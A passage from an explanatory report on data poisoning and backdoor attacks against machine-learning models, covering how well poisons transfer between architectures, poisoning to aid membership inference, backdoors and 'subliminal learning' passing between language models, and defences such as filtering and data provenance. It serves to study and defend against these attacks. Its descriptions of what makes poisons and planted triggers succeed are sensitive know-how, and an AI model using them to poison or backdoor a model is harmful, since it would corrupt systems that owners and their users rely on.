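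But the mixture included the victim's architecture every time, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the mixture would work against an unpublished design. The closest test was an attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the model's design. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 put the wrong answer first in one of five training runs and among the top five answers in all of them. The researchers allowed larger changes to the images than in the earlier tests and tried only one target. The low success rate suggests that knowing the architecture could help an attacker more when it is secret, but five runs are weak evidence.

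### Which secrets protect a model?

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, took away one piece of the attacker's knowledge at a time. They poisoned an image classifier and a detector that identifies malicious Android apps from facts about each app, such as the permissions it requests. The detector wasn't a neural network, so they changed its learning algorithm or settings instead of an architecture.

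| What the attacker doesn't know | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 70% | 50% |
| Architecture, or algorithm and settings | 65%, 67% | 33%, 35% |
| Some of the features | 63%, 71% | 3%, 12% |
| Some of the training data | 68% | 27% |

(Where a cell has two figures, the researchers tested two versions of the gap. The figures count attacks that worked on both the attacker's stand-in and the victim.)

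Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret adds little protection to the image classifier. Using the wrong architecture lowered the attack's success rate by three to five percentage points. Even with full knowledge, 78 of 100 attacks worked on the attacker's own network but only 70 of those 78 also worked on the victim, because training has random elements. This randomness therefore reduced the attacker's success more than the wrong architecture did. However, the wrong architectures were closer to the right one than a ResNet is to a VGG. One had one fewer hidden layer, and the other had half as many neurons in its fully connected layers.

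The same gaps in knowledge reduced the success of adversarial examples much more. In a test on handwritten digits, their success rate fell from 80% with full knowledge to 10% and 20% with the two wrong architectures. This fits *DeepSniffer*'s finding that the right architecture greatly improves such attacks. Results on adversarial examples are therefore poor evidence for claims about poisoning, even though both attacks rely on a substitute model.

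Hiding the list of features protected the malware detector best. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded only 12% of the time. Recovering a network's layers would reveal how many inputs it takes, but not which features of an app they represent.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* gives a reason why having the right architecture only sometimes matters. For small changes, an attack prepared on a substitute has a fraction of the effect of one prepared on the victim itself. That fraction is roughly the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, so a cosine of 0.6 makes the attack about 60% as effective. Networks with different architectures can have similar gradients, and differences in training can make gradients differ even when the architecture is the same. The paper first derives this result for adversarial examples, then extends the same reasoning to poisoning.

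The paper also finds that less complex models, trained with a heavier penalty on large weights, tend to have smaller gradients and are harder to attack. Owners can get this protection without keeping anything secret. Poisons that lower a model's overall accuracy transfer less easily than those aimed at a few inputs, because the attacker has to change far more of the model's predictions.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the owner's training settings can greatly affect whether poisoning works. They repeated published attacks under the original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. When the owner used a more common optimiser and varied the training images by flipping and shifting them, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of the method that prepares poisons on several networks fell from 88% to 19%. Another attack's success rate fell from 69%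 to 18% when they changed the victim to a ResNet-18. Some architectures may simply be harder to poison, so an attacker who knows the design could at least estimate the chance of success.

Geiping and colleagues also found that the attack works less often when the model's owner varies the training images. Their attack succeeded every time when the owner didn't vary them, and 32.5% of the time when he did. The success rate rose to 91% when the attacker varied his own images in the same way while preparing the poison. The attacker can't learn from the chip how the owner varies the images, but he can make a good guess, because nearly everyone flips and shifts them.

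### When a stolen copy would help most

None of the experiments by Shafahi, Geiping or Suciu used a model stolen from the victim. Their results suggest that whether a stolen model would be useful depends on how the owner makes the next version.

| How the owner trains the next version | Best stand-in for the attacker | What theft adds |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights, with a published design | Networks of several public designs | Little |
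| From random weights, with a secret design | A network of the same design | Possibly a lot, but nobody has measured it |
| From published weights | The same published weights | Which ones to download |
| From the current version's own weights | The current version | The weights themselves |

The last row best supports the claim that extraction assists poisoning. Suppose the camera company keeps its network's early layers and retrains only the last one whenever the factory makes a new part. An attacker who has the weights of those early layers is in the same position as Shafahi and colleagues, who needed a single image. With only the architecture, he would have to train a stand-in, which would have different features. A substitute trained on the camera's answers can also use different features, even when it gives the same answers.

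Power measurements on deep networks showed that reading all the weights from a chip is much harder than recovering the architecture, so an attacker may find it easier to bribe someone who labels photographs.

### Poisoning as a help to membership inference

Kurian and colleagues present membership inference and poisoning as two separate uses of a stolen model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on models and their data, reports that poisoning can also make membership inference easier. One example is the set of attacks that Jagielski and co-authors carried out through distilled copies.

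An attacker might add near-copies of a patient's record with the wrong diagnosis to the training data. The model can then get the true record right only by memorising it, so its answer depends more on whether that record was in the training data. In the earlier LiRA example, the average scores were 4 with the record and 2 without it. If poisoning lowered the second average to 0 and changed nothing else, the attack would find 82% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, up from 14%.

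Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that an attacker could alter the data to make a chosen record more important, since the most important records are also the most exposed. They also found that a small number of backdoor images works better if the attacker plants the trigger in important records. Their method ranks records using only the dataset, so an attacker needs access to the data to choose records this way. Stealing the architecture doesn't provide that access.

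### What a copy inherits

A thief who copies a model may also copy its backdoors. A functionally equivalent copy has every backdoor of the original, but distillation is less likely to reproduce one. If none of the thief's 60,000 photographs includes someone wearing the glasses that trigger the backdoor, the victim model's answers won't show what the glasses do. The distilled copy may therefore be safer than the original in this respect, though this isn't guaranteed.

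Wang and Luan mention research in which a backdoor in the victim model made later extraction less effective. Some owners also send altered answers to suspected copyists, which is a kind of poisoning because the copyists train on bad data.

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that others have since found the effect in a second family of open models.

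Cloud and colleagues found that the trait normally passed on only when both models started from the same weights. Sharing an architecture is not enough, because two networks with the same architecture can start from different random weights and then represent the same idea in unrelated ways. A Qwen model distilled from Claude is therefore unlikely to pick up traits this way. The risk is greater when a thief starts from the same public model as the victim.

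An attacker could also use the effect to poison a model with harmless-looking text, but would need to know which weights the owner starts from. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a few added weights. If that is right, the effect may not occur when an owner trains all the weights, which would reduce the risk to both the thief and the owner.

### Filtering and tracing the data

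Owners can look for poisoned examples before they train. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a filter that compares each image with the images whose features are most similar. If a poisoned frog image has features like an airplane's, four of its five nearest neighbours might be airplanes, and the filter can then discard it.

Filtering out images with unusual features works against poisons that can be detected by their features, but gradient matching doesn't need a feature collision. Geiping and colleagues tried such a filter on a class in which 2,000 of 5,000 images were poisoned. It removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned, compared with about 200 if the 500 had been chosen at random.

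Another defense is to discard training examples that make the model worse. Suciu and colleagues tested this on 97 successful attacks against the malware detector, and it prevented none of them. A version that checked for errors on the target itself prevented 15%. For the image classifier, the owner would have had to train over 50,000 networks to check the examples one by one.

Differential privacy should also limit the influence of a poisoned record, but the limit loosens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. With ε = 0.1, one poisoned record can make a successful attack at most about 1.1 times as likely, but 50 can make it up to 148 times as likely. Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 to bring their attack's success rate below 15%.

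An owner could get better protection by controlling where the data come from. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a program that uses Twitter posts, among other data, to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker could write posts but not change the public databases that supplied the rest, and the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. Geiping and colleagues likewise conclude that owners should secure their whole process for collecting and handling data.

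None of these defences relies on keeping the architecture secret. Secrecy might help a little with filtering, because an attacker who copied the network a filter uses could test poisoned examples against the copy. But a company that controls who photographs and labels its parts has the same protection whether or not it publishes its network's design.

Developers of large language models can't check their data in this way, because nobody can read trillions of tokens. They can record the source of each document and limit how much they take from sites that anyone can edit. If they find a backdoor, the records would help them trace the documents that caused it. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the owner can then inspect both the data and the trained model.
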